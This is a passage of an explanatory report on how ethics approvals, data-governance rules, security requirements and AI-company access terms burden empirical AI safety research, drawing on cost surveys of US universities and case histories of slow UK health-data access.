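# How compliance overhead shapes who can do empirical AI safety research

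## What approvals does an AI safety experiment need?

Empirical AI safety researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, study how the systems affect their users, and examine records of how people use them. Some of this work needs no approval, but other projects must be approved by an ethics committee, a hospital's data office or an AI company's legal department before they start, and sometimes again before the results are published. Compliance overhead is the money, staff time, delay and uncertainty that these requirements add to a project.

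AI safety researchers work in very different settings. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. Government bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, produced with Google's support. Other researchers work at universities or at nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. There are also independent researchers and fellows, who often rely on short grants and have no compliance office. An outside researcher is anyone who studies an AI system without working for its developer.

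*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough headcount of who runs one expensive kind of safety research, trials of whether AI improves human performance. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another type of organisation. Fourteen were at US institutions. The sample surely undercounts companies, since only one industry researcher responded despite repeated approaches.

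The approvals an experiment needs depend largely on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs only on services that its developer controls or authorises. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and then run, inspect or alter the model.

### Where the overhead comes from

Data governance means the rules and decisions about who may use a dataset, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Whoever holds the data imposes it, usually under privacy law, to protect the people the records describe. A common example is MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records distributed through the platform PhysioNet. To get access, researchers must take a course in human-subjects research, obtain PhysioNet credentials and sign a data use agreement. According to the instructions for Georgia Tech's *May 12, 2026 CoE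 and BME co-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Makerspace Hackathon*, students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference, and the credentials can arrive late.

The agreement also affects which AI systems a researcher can test. It prohibits sharing the records with third parties, including through an online interface, and this covers the company that runs a closed model. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends that researchers run models on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service instead has to verify that the provider doesn't keep the text, train on it or let employees read it. The privacy rule therefore has the side effect of pushing researchers towards open-weight models.

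Ethics approval protects the people who take part in research. It comes from an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK. Universities and hospitals run their own boards, and commercial boards review projects for a fee. A board can exempt a project from full review, as the one at Paskov's organisation did for the 16 interviews, but someone still has to submit the project and wait for the ruling.

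Governments, biosafety committees and AI developers impose security requirements to guard against accidents with dangerous materials, the spread of hazardous knowledge and the theft of models. Hurel and colleagues list the risks developers take when they give evaluators access, including stolen models, compromised passwords and access that continues after the project ends.

Access terms are the conditions an AI company sets for outsiders who want more than the public product, such as confidentiality agreements, limits on publication, and a fixed period of use. They protect the company's trade secrets and reputation, and they protect the public from misuse. Policy researchers call it "structured access" when outsiders use a closed model through a controlled interface or agreement instead of being given the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on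 Frontier AI Models*, categorized the kinds of access such an arrangement might offer, from sending prompts to changing the model's internal workings.

### Five typical studies

| Study | Ethics board | Data holder | Security | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability work on an open-weight model | None | None | None | None beyond the licence |
| Trial of AI help for novices with a hazardous task | Approval | None | Biosafety committee, suitable laboratory, review before publication | Models with safety filters off |
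| Analysis of real chat logs | Approval | Consent of the users; agreement for later reuse | Removal of identifying details | None if users donate the logs |
| Medical AI system tested on patient records | Varies by country and type of study | Application, data protection assessment, approval | Often work inside a secure facility | None for open-weight models; often a contract for closed ones |
| Evaluation of an unreleased model | None unless people take part | None | The developer's conditions | Confidentiality agreement, sometimes approval of the text |

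Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A student might download an open-weight model, run it on rented chips, record the intermediate numbers it computes, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This involves no human participants or private records, so neither an ethics board nor a data holder has to approve it. Bucknall and Trager rank interpretability among the areas that demand the deepest access to a model, because researchers often need both to inspect and to modify its internals. Open-weight models allow both free of charge. Using private data adds some requirements. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of how to monitor medical language models, used de-identified notes from MIMIC, which required credentials and a data use agreement but no further ethics approval.

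The trial of novices is at the other extreme. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol and every amendment. The project had a biosafety committee and a biosafety level 2 laboratory, where participants could start only after safety training. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The models ran without their safety classifiers,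 the filters that catch dangerous requests, and the paper acknowledges help from staff at all three companies.

Besides completing the paperwork, the team used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that no participant could assemble anything dangerous. As a result, nobody attempted the whole process from end to end, a limitation Hong and colleagues acknowledge. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, which was not a significant difference. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory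 work. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so the 2025 trial is already out of date. But researchers who could run only the computer version, because they had no laboratory or biosafety committee, would have seen only the larger effect.

Research on chat logs involves people who may already have come to harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological damage from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. With an ethics board's approval, the team collected conversations that volunteers uploaded through a survey. A support organisation supplied more logs with the users' consent, after removing identifying details. The team didn't need permission from any AI company because the users provided their own records. However,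 this approach produced a small, self-selected sample, and Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers.

The team did not release the logs in full, so the next group of researchers has to seek its own permissions. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from such conversations, releases only manually reviewed, anonymised portions, under a data use agreement. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which draws on 185 reports, requires both an agreement and the data controller's approval for access even to the de-identified coded data.

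The British case is unusually well documented for research on patient records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for unsafe prescriptions in the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, and a clinician then evaluated its output. The team completed a data access request form and a data protection impact assessment, and a regional group approved the study. Each body that controlled the data could withdraw its patients. The records stayed in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that they cannot take away. The team had access from 8 June to 8 November 2025.

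So the team had to run the model inside the facility, where they installed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released two months into that window, on two high-end chips. Only one clinician supplied the reference judgements, and Normand and colleagues attribute the lack of a formal check against other clinicians to limited resources within the TRE. But working there gave the team access to the records of more than 2.1 million adults. Among the 277 patients in the final sample, the model caught every case where something was wrong but got all the problems and the remedy right for only 47% of patients, a gap that a yes-or-no score would have hidden.

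Similar work faces different requirements elsewhere. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a US study, received exemptions from full oversight from two ethics boards and ran OpenAI's models on a cloud service under a health-privacy contract. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* had permission from an ethics committee in Sichuan to send de-identified notes to an outside provider's servers without a formal data processing agreement. Requirements also depend on how a study is classified. UK guidance exempts some research on public or fully anonymised data from committee review, and *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, relied on this exemption. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), which included a service evaluation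 on anonymised NHS data, needed no committee approval either, but two of its researchers still needed an institutional tie, which they had through honorary NHS contracts.

An evaluation of an unreleased model may involve no participants or private records, in which case the approvals it needs come from the developer. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published account. METR received the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning, none of which ordinary customers could get before release. Evaluators have little time in such arrangements. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods that evaluators reported: three weeks for METR with GPT-5 in 2025, and eight days for the biosecurity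 group SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

A trial like the one with 153 novices could not fit into eight days, even if an ethics board approved it. But some human trials do use unreleased models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the more than 2,000 who registered, and ended with 527 usable red teams (teams that act as attackers).

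### The hypothesis, and what else could explain the pattern

The first part of the hypothesis is that compliance overhead concentrates empirical AI safety research in large, well-resourced institutions, because a form or a legal review takes a team of three about as much work as a team of three hundred. The second is that overhead narrows what researchers study, because people who can't get permission, or can't wait for it, turn to questions that don't require it. Either could be true without the other. If hundreds of independent researchers all studied the same few open-weight models, the field would be dispersed but its agenda would be narrow. A dozen big institutes, on the other hand, might study a wide range of questions between them.

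Some evidence supports the narrowing. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 said that access strongly influenced which projects they chose, and some had dropped work on behaviours that only the most capable models show. Normand and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. That figure fits the hypothesis, but invented patients and exam questions are also quicker and cheaper to use, so the need for permission can't be the only reason. On concentration, Hurel and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier policy work that over-strict access rules could centralise power and stifle critical research, but this is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

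Several of the cases above suggest that compliance rules do not always limit who can do research, and that they sometimes make access possible. Any team that can pay may hire a commercial ethics board. The chat-log study had fourteen authors, including two independent researchers who worked alongside colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere. The NHS procedure was slow, but it opened records that researchers could not otherwise have used.

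Large institutions can also pay for computing, match company salaries and attract people with rare skills, and no change in the rules would remove these advantages. A rough way to separate overhead from other barriers is to ask whether a burden would disappear without the rule. Without ethics rules, the novice trial would not have needed an ethics application, but it would still have needed the laboratory, the participants' wages and eight weeks of sessions. One of the people who ran that trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. In the post, ethics approval is one of several jobs, along with designing the tasks and recruiting participants. The writer considers a shortage of talent, especially people who are excellent at operations, the main obstacle to more such trials, and plays down cost.

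That is good evidence that paperwork is not the only obstacle. But operations staff often handle approvals, so a shortage of them is partly a shortage of people to do compliance work. The account also comes from a team that finished its trial, and a group that gave up at the ethics application would not have published an account like this one.

Company secrecy is the hardest barrier to separate from overhead, because outsiders negotiate access terms that determine how much a company keeps secret. The weeks an evaluator spends agreeing a contract and waiting for a company's lawyers count as overhead, but a company's flat refusal to share a model or a result does not, since there is no procedure to follow and a bigger legal department would not help. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three will probably never be published, for proprietary or security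 reasons.

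## Why can the same rule weigh more on a small team?

The same rule can burden a three-person nonprofit much more than a university, even when both fill in the same form. The nonprofit has fewer projects over which to spread the cost of a compliance officer or a secure server. Its funding may run out before approval arrives, and it may have nobody with the legal authority to sign the agreement. If it can't predict whether it will be approved, it may decide not to apply.

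### Fixed costs

An organisation pays some compliance costs every year, however many projects it runs. They include the salary of someone who knows the rules, staff training, secure computers and a lawyer's time on standard contracts. Other costs come with each application, mainly the hours that researchers spend on the form and on reviewers' questions. If F is the yearly fixed cost, n is the number of projects and v is the cost of each application, then:

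overhead per project = F/n + v

In an invented example, F is $60,000, v is $3,000 and each project has a budget of $150,000. An institution with 30 projects pays $5,000 in overhead on each, or 3.3% of the budget. A team with one project pays $63,000, or 42%. The table uses the same figures for organisations between these two sizes, and adds a single-project team that pays an outside service $8,000 instead of building its own compliance office.

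| Projects a year | Fixed cost per project | Cost of application | Overhead per project | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $3,000 | $63,000 | 42% |
| 3 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 | 15.3% |
| 10 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 | 6% |
| 30 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | 3.3% |
| 1, with a shared service | $8,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 | 7.3% |

Most of the savings from size come with the first few projects. Growing from one project to three saves $40,000 per project, while growing from ten to thirty saves only $4,000. If real costs look anything like this, fixed costs put very small teams at a serious disadvantage but give a huge university little advantage over a mid-sized one.

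The shared service removes most of small teams' disadvantage. At $8,000 a project, it is cheaper than an in-house office for any organisation with seven or fewer projects. Commercial ethics boards, such as the one that reviewed the trial with 153 novices, already work roughly this way, and a shared secure computing facility can do the same for sensitive data.

Fixed costs are lumpier in practice than in the formula. At Northeastern University, one and a half full-time employees work on research security compliance, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). The same staffing would take up half of a three-person team. A founder would probably do the work in the evenings instead, and those hours would never appear in the accounts.

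Each new rule can also bring its own F. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) that 62% of the federal research rules that agencies have adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* attributes researchers' administrative load to the sum of many requirements from many offices, rather than to a few terrible ones.

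### Delay, eligibility and uncertainty

Extra money can't recover time lost waiting for an approval. Suppose a researcher has a six-month fellowship and needs an approval that takes four months. Even if the researcher applies on the first day, only two months remain to collect and analyse the data and write up the results. The same wait takes up only 11% of a three-year grant, and the grant-holder probably has other work to do in the meantime. A permanent laboratory that hosts a fellow can also apply before the fellow arrives.

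A second approval that can begin only after the first, or a protocol change that has to go back to the board, could easily use up the remaining two months. A shared service would help only if it were also faster. The sensible choice for the fellow is often a project that needs no approval.

Eligibility rules can exclude researchers regardless of how much they can pay. A data holder may require a contract signed by someone authorised to bind a legal entity. Universities have an office that handles this, but independent researchers don't, and neither do fellows whose programme isn't a formal employer. For them, F in the formula includes the cost of setting up an organisation, and if the rule requires a university, even that won't make them eligible.

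Small teams usually get around this by relying on another institution's standing, as two *ClinQueryAgent* researchers did with honorary NHS contracts. But this creates work for the host institution. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of US federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce grant paperwork, surveys lead researchers on federal grants. Its *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) found that more than half of those who oversaw subcontracts to other institutions lost substantial research time to them. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that university administrators also spend a lot of time negotiating subcontracts and monitoring the organisations that receive them. The FDP now offers standard templates for subcontracts and data agreements, which should reduce the work of hosting.

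Uncertainty about approval is harder on a small team than on a large institution, even when both face the same odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each application has a 50% chance of success and that the decisions are independent. An institution that submits 30 can expect about 15 approvals, and its chance of getting none is about one in a billion. A team that submits one has a 50% chance of having no project after preparing the application and waiting for the answer. The team may therefore reasonably avoid a research question that the institution would try.

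Vague rules make this worse, because nobody can tell how likely they are to break one. The National Academies committee found that institutions often read unclear requirements in the strictest way. Some, especially small and medium-sized ones, turn down any research with even a slight risk of breaking a rule.

Approval statistics leave out people who never applied, so it's hard to say how many stayed away because of uncertainty. A quarter of the researchers whom Schneider and colleagues surveyed said they were less likely to apply for federal grants than in the past. This is weak evidence about small teams, because everyone surveyed already held a federal grant, and many also complained about low success rates, which would discourage applicants even without the paperwork.

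### What US universities report

The best figures on cost by size are in *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022), by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of more than 200 US research universities, medical centres and research institutes. COGR asked its members what they would spend in one year on new federal disclosure rules, which require researchers on federal grants to report all their funding, posts and affiliations, including foreign ones. The rules apply to institutions of every size. Of the 26 members that gave complete answers, 22 had at least $100 million a year in federal research spending and four had less.

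The large institutions put their costs at $444,008 on average, and the small ones at $100,202. But the large ones had nearly 13 times as much federal research money, so the rules cost them $0.98 per $1,000 of that money, compared with $2.78 at the small institutions.

We would expect this pattern if much of the cost is fixed. A straight line through the two averages gives a fixed cost of about $71,000 per institution, plus about $820 for every million dollars of federal research. Because there are only two averages, and one covers just four institutions, the true fixed cost could easily be half or double that estimate.

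Among the large institutions, cost rose only slowly with size. Those with $100–199 million in federal research averaged about $405,000, and those with more than $500 million averaged about $540,000. But costs varied widely within a size band. Of the five institutions with $400–499 million, one reported $4,687 and another $655,750. These two either complied in very different ways or counted very different things.

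There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers:

- The institutions volunteered, reported their own costs and forecast some of them. The only check that COGR describes is a request that each institution review its own answers.
- The totals leave out the time of the researchers themselves, which may be the largest cost of all.
- They mix one-off purchases with yearly costs. Three large institutions each reported more than $700,000 for information technology, which pulls the average well above the median of about $269,000.
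- COGR campaigns for lighter rules and fuller reimbursement. It told participants in its 2026 compliance-cost questionnaire from COGR that it would use their answers for advocacy.

Institutions that spend little on compliance can still have a heavy workload. Only one of the four small institutions reported any technology costs, and COGR suggests that the others may have lacked the money for new systems and done the work by hand.

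Even so, the small institutions spent less than 0.3% of their federal research money on these rules, far below the 42% in the invented example. All of them had at least $15 million a year in federal research, far more than a three-person AI safety group, so none was close to the size at which fixed costs take up a large share of the budget. A group funded by private donations also doesn't have to make these disclosures. The survey is decent evidence that the relative burden falls with size, but it doesn't estimate what an AI safety team pays for ethics approval, data or model access.

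A second survey seems to show a much stronger effect, but its cost figures are weak evidence of what institutions spent. For COGR's *Data Management and Sharing (DMS) and the Cost of Compliance* (2023), 34 institutions assessed a new data-sharing policy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The yearly cost came to about $1.38 million at the 29 large institutions and $1.07 million at the five small ones. Instead of reporting dollars, the institutions rated the burden on each office from 1 to 4. COGR then converted the ratings into dollars on a single scale, so a 3 became $75,000 regardless of an institution's size. Similar ratings therefore had to produce similar cost estimates.

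The National Academies committee repeats both sets of figures with fewer caveats. It attributes the $444,008 average to all 116 institutions with more than $100 million in federal research, although only 22 of them answered.

The FDP surveys cover researchers' own time, which COGR's first survey left out. In 2012, 13,453 lead researchers at 111 institutions responded, 26% of those invited. They estimated that 42% of their research time on federal projects went to meeting requirements rather than active research. In 2018, the estimate was 44.3%.

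These numbers cover much more than compliance, though people often quote them as the burden of regulation. In 2012 the 42% included 15.4% for writing proposals and 7.6% for writing reports, and Schneider and colleagues accept that some of this writing contributes to the research. The remaining administration, including hiring and managing budgets, took about a fifth of research time. Ethics review does stand out, however, because about 70% of the researchers who needed it for work on people said it took substantial time.

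The breakdown by institution partly supports the idea that small research offices leave more work to the researcher. Administration after the award took 19.3% of research time at colleges without doctoral programmes, the most of any type of institution. Someone who teaches most of the week also has fewer research hours, so any fixed task takes a larger share of them. But the lowest figure, 11.4%, came from independent research institutes, so an organisation evidently doesn't need to be a big university to limit this work.

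Other results don't fit a simple explanation based on size. In the 2018 survey, according to Masucci, the load was heavier for researchers who had funding from several agencies, multiple grants, or more than $500,000 a year in direct costs. The total share also varied little between institutions where figures are available. Leonard's *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)* (2020) reports a share of 44.6% at Virginia Commonwealth University, where only 92 researchers responded, compared with 46.6% in its peer category and 44.3% overall.

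All of these figures are people's own estimates of their time, and researchers who resent paperwork may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. A more serious problem for this question is that the FDP surveyed only grant-holders at its member institutions, so it missed anyone who gave up or whose employer couldn't handle a federal grant.

More administrative staff would help, but perhaps only partly. Researchers in the 2012 survey thought adequate administrative support would save them about 27% of the time they spent on requirements. They would still have to do most of the work themselves, presumably because an administrator can't explain an experiment to an ethics board as well as the person who designed it.

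Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, looked at the offices that provide this support. In 2025 it helped run two workshops on the use of AI in research administration. One had 31 participants and the other 32, and each workshop drew from 13 institutions. Many participants came from what US policy calls emerging research institutions, the roughly 2,600 colleges and universities that receive a disproportionately small amount of federal research funding. According to Ithaka S+R, thin staffing limits how much research these institutions can take on, and their small research portfolios leave them unable to hire more staff.

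These institutions can't raise n until they have covered the fixed cost F. This might plausibly explain how fixed costs keep small institutions small, but Ithaka S+R did not measure it. It reports opinions that administrators gave at workshops about AI tools, and does not compare costs or approval times.

### Extra layers in large institutions

Large institutions also create extra work for themselves. The National Academies committee notes that the large administrative staffs that manage compliance can add bureaucracy and slow down the people they are supposed to help. National Academies members also complain that universities impose requirements beyond the federal ones. A university researcher may need agreement from a department, a research office, a security team and a lawyer before submitting an application, while a three-person nonprofit can settle the same question in a short conversation.

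The Ithaka S+R workshops included one such contrast, though it concerned adopting AI tools rather than approving research. At Southern Utah University, a small teaching-focused institution, individuals pushed projects forward without formal committee oversight. They could experiment quickly, but the work fell on a few people who were already busy. The University of California San Diego had more procedure, with separate governance bodies for academic and administrative uses. But it also had the resources to automate part of its contract review, and it cut the drafting time for confidentiality agreements by about 70%.

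Internal layers of bureaucracy raise v, the cost of each application, and usually add delay. In the invented example, the institution with 30 projects pays $2,000 per project in fixed costs and $3,000 for the application. If its own committees tripled the application cost to $9,000, its overhead would reach $11,000 per project, the same as for a single-project team with a shared service. Its application cost would have to reach $61,000 before it lost its advantage over a single-project team without a shared service. Bureaucracy could plausibly cancel the benefit of size where small teams can buy compliance as a service, but it is unlikely to do so where they have to build everything themselves.

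Small and medium-sized institutions that refuse slightly risky research may also respond to a rule by adding several rounds of internal review. They have less experience than large institutions in judging which risks are real, and one mistake could cost them a larger share of their funding.

Funding rules sometimes favour organisations outside universities. US universities can recover administrative costs from federal grants only up to 26% of most direct costs. COGR says nearly all of them already spend more than that, so they must pay any new compliance costs themselves. The cap doesn't apply to nonprofits or companies, so an AI safety nonprofit with a federal grant may be able to charge the government for compliance work that a university has to fund itself.

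Regulators can also spare small institutions the fixed cost entirely. The disclosure rules that COGR studied have no size threshold, but a related requirement to run a full research security programme applies only to institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. In July 2026 the US Defense Department suspended a November deadline for outside certification under NIST SP 800-171, a security standard that the NIH also applies to some health data. According to EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for university technology staff, the department set up a task force to reduce the burden, especially on small and mid-sized organisations.

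## How long does it take, and what does it cost, to get health data?

Researchers in the UK commonly wait a year or more for linked patient records, which combine information about the same person from separate databases, such as hospital admissions and deaths. Some have waited more than three years. NHS England's fees range from under £10,000 for a simple request to about £200,000 for several years of regular data deliveries.

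Most AI safety research doesn't use patient records, so these figures apply directly only to tests of medical AI, like the medication study in Cheshire and Merseyside. But health researchers have recorded their delays in much more detail than AI safety researchers have, and their accounts are the best evidence of how waiting and fixed costs work in practice.

### One application from start to finish

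*Accessing routinely collected health data to improve clinical trials* (Macnair, Love and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually detailed account of getting health data. The team worked with a specialist clinical trials unit at University College London (UCL), whose Add-Aspirin trial tests whether daily aspirin stops early-stage cancer from returning. They wanted participants' records from England's national cancer registry to see whether such records could help with long-term follow-up.

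- **2012:** The team asks the registry's predecessor whether access is feasible and what to budget for it.
- **March 2014:** An ethics committee approves the trial. The consent forms already mention routine health records.
- **2018:** A meeting with the office that releases the data settles which documents the team needs. New data protection law has made the consent forms inadequate, so the team writes a public privacy notice. It also updates its security paperwork.
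- **December 2018:** The team submits the application.
- **January to June 2019:** The office asks for revisions. The registry moves the project's analyst to more urgent work, and the replacements suggest requesting more data.
- **August to November 2019:** The two sides negotiate and sign a contract.
- **December 2019:** Another new analyst has reviewed the request and suggested more recent data, so both sides have had to sign again. The team sends the participants' identifying details for matching.
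- **6 February 2020:** The data arrives.

Getting the data took about 13 months from application to delivery, for a team that had planned for it from the start and whose participants had consented. Much of that time was spent negotiating contracts and waiting for analysts, and a better-written application would not have shortened either.

The unit's other trial, PATCH, had not planned to use routine records, and its request went much worse. The team first approached two data holders in 2014. Both said the consent form was too vague to link their records without approval from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of identifiable patient information. The project stalled in 2017. When the team tried again in 2018, the trial was changing its sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for it, and the advisory group couldn't approve an application until that was settled.

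An advice centre at the Medical Research Council then judged the original consent wording sufficient. One holder agreed to go ahead without the group's approval, provided it didn't have to send its records elsewhere for linking. It delivered data eight months after the formal application. The other, NHS Digital (now part of NHS England), took 15 months. Its data arrived in May 2020, about six years after the first conversation.

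### How long other researchers waited

Published waiting times are hard to compare. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, a guide for potential users, warns that quoted "access times" often cover only the wait for approval, and that the data may arrive much later.

*Researcher access to mental health data*, by Russell, Ford and colleagues, has the largest sample. It reports a late 2019 survey of 63 people, of whom 52 had applied for data or were still applying. The researchers recruited them mostly through social media, with an invitation about improving data access, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. But some applicants were still waiting, so their final times must have been longer than the survey shows.

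*The Road to Hell Winds On* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of congenital heart disease, also at UCL. LAUNCHES linked five national datasets, and CHAMPION reused that data and added more. Three other accounts each follow a single project: *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes*, about an epilepsy trial; *Protocol for the PROSECCA study*, about using AI to predict how patients respond to radiotherapy; and *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*.

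| Account | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 52 applicants | First contact to access, or to the survey if still waiting | Median 12 months, range 2–70 |
| Macnair and colleagues, three applications | Formal application to delivery | 8, 13 and 15 months |
| Taylor and colleagues, LAUNCHES | Start of study to last dataset | 30 months |
| Taylor and colleagues, CHAMPION | First submission to last of the datasets first requested | 40 months |
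| *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes* | Preparation, approvals and submission only | 18 months |
| *Protocol for the PROSECCA study* | First discussions to first linked data | 28 months |
| *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* | Start of process to time of writing, with no linked data yet | 34 months |

CHAMPION is the most surprising of these, because the team already held much of the data and knew the system. The regulators still treated it as a new study. The team had to submit 44 documents (445 pages) to 12 regulators, compared with 39 documents and 11 regulators for LAUNCHES. Some of the delay came from the pandemic, when regulators put COVID research first. Three of the nine data deliveries across the two studies also lacked fields or detail the team had requested, and the corrections took four, five and 17 months.

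When the team added a research objective and asked for updated records, the approvals took ten months. One of the datasets arrived two years later, a month before the funding ended.

Delays like these are especially awkward for tests of medical AI, because a developer may replace the model several times over 30 months. If the team then wants to ask a new question about the latest model, it may need to amend every approval.

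These accounts surely overstate the typical wait, because researchers who get their data in six weeks rarely publish papers about the wait. A survey in the Australian state of Victoria, *The knowledge and reuse practices of researchers utilising government health information assets*, found that about 45% of 74 responses rated requesting data as easy or very easy, and 27% as difficult or very difficult. Protecting health records therefore doesn't have to mean long waits, though the survey measured perceived difficulty rather than time.

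### Fees and the cost of qualifying

NHS England charges for processing a request, not for the data itself. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges* gives these examples of three-year agreements at prices from April 2026, before tax:

| Request | Total fee |
|---|---|
| Two datasets covering three years, delivered once | £9,641 |
| Three hospital datasets covering 21 years, plus death records, delivered once | £38,899 |
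| Seven datasets, delivered every quarter for three years | £205,485 |

The last example prices each dataset at £586 a quarter, although the price list gives £445. At the listed price it would cost £193,641.

The application costs only £1,431. Most of the remaining fee depends on how much data the team wants, how often it wants it, and how many datasets NHS England has to link. A small team pays as much as a large university for the same request, but it can reduce the fee by asking for fewer years of data.

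A project may have to pay fees to several data holders. Taylor and colleagues paid £55,650 for LAUNCHES and £24,456 for CHAMPION, and some charges recur each year they keep the data. These totals exclude staff time, which may well have cost more. The team recommends having a research coordinator throughout such a project, ideally full-time at least during set-up. After set-up, LAUNCHES needed 75 more documents and CHAMPION needed 92, for amendments and annual renewals.

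The team can't spread these costs by sharing the dataset with other researchers. It will eventually have to destroy the linked data, and two organisations that might have hosted the data decided not to because of the governance requirements. The team has published the code that prepares the data, but the next group will still have to apply for the records itself.

The biggest fixed burden is probably qualifying to apply. For many NHS datasets, an institution must show that it meets a security standard called the Data Security and Protection Toolkit. According to Russell and colleagues, this takes at least a year and, when they wrote, involved more than 300 requirements. Many universities hadn't met the standard, and 38% of the 52 applicants said this had caused them problems. A new nonprofit would therefore spend at least a year on the toolkit before its first application.

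### Who gives up and who is refused

None of these studies breaks down applications, withdrawals and refusals by type of institution, so the evidence on who loses out is indirect. Russell and colleagues didn't ask people where they worked, to encourage candour.

Eleven people in the survey had not applied for data. Ten of them expected difficulties, including four who didn't think they would have the time, and two had been unable to get as far as an application. Among those who did apply, eight struggled to find someone senior enough to sign the form, and seven said their university couldn't or wouldn't put resources into supporting the application. Applicants evidently need administrators with time to help them, as well as a university affiliation.

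Access rules may also reduce the total number of users. Russell and colleagues cite figures for two rounds of the same national mental health survey. The 2007 round, available from the UK Data Service, had 288 new downloads between 2016 and 2019. The 2014 round, which required an application to NHS Digital, had 22 unique users by August 2019. One person can download a file several times, but that is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap.

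Being able to pay for health data doesn't guarantee access to it. Some UK data holders refuse to give drug companies even anonymised data, or require an academic to lead the research, according to *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026). Its publisher, the ABPI, is the industry's trade body and is lobbying for equal access. Such a rule would exclude a wealthy company but not a university with far less money, and it could affect AI companies that want to test their own medical systems. *Health Data Linkage for UK Public Interest Research* (Mourby, Doidge and colleagues, 2019) found that academic requests to NHS Digital could instead suffer because the same process handled requests from public authorities and companies.

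Some refusals have nothing to do with the applicant. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes a New Zealand study that applied to eight agencies. Seven agreed, and the eighth said it lacked the capacity for such a large task. The ABPI reports that for more than three years, NHS Digital and then NHS England couldn't carry out essential linkages for a major GP research database, although the permissions and contract were in place.

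The longest delays above happened to teams at UCL, a large university with specialist staff, so an institution's size doesn't get its researchers data sooner. But it does help them cope with a long wait. Taylor and colleagues had funders who let them pause the study, a coordinator to keep the approvals current, and other work to publish. They eventually produced 17 papers from the two studies.

### Reform in the UK, and the lesson of care.data

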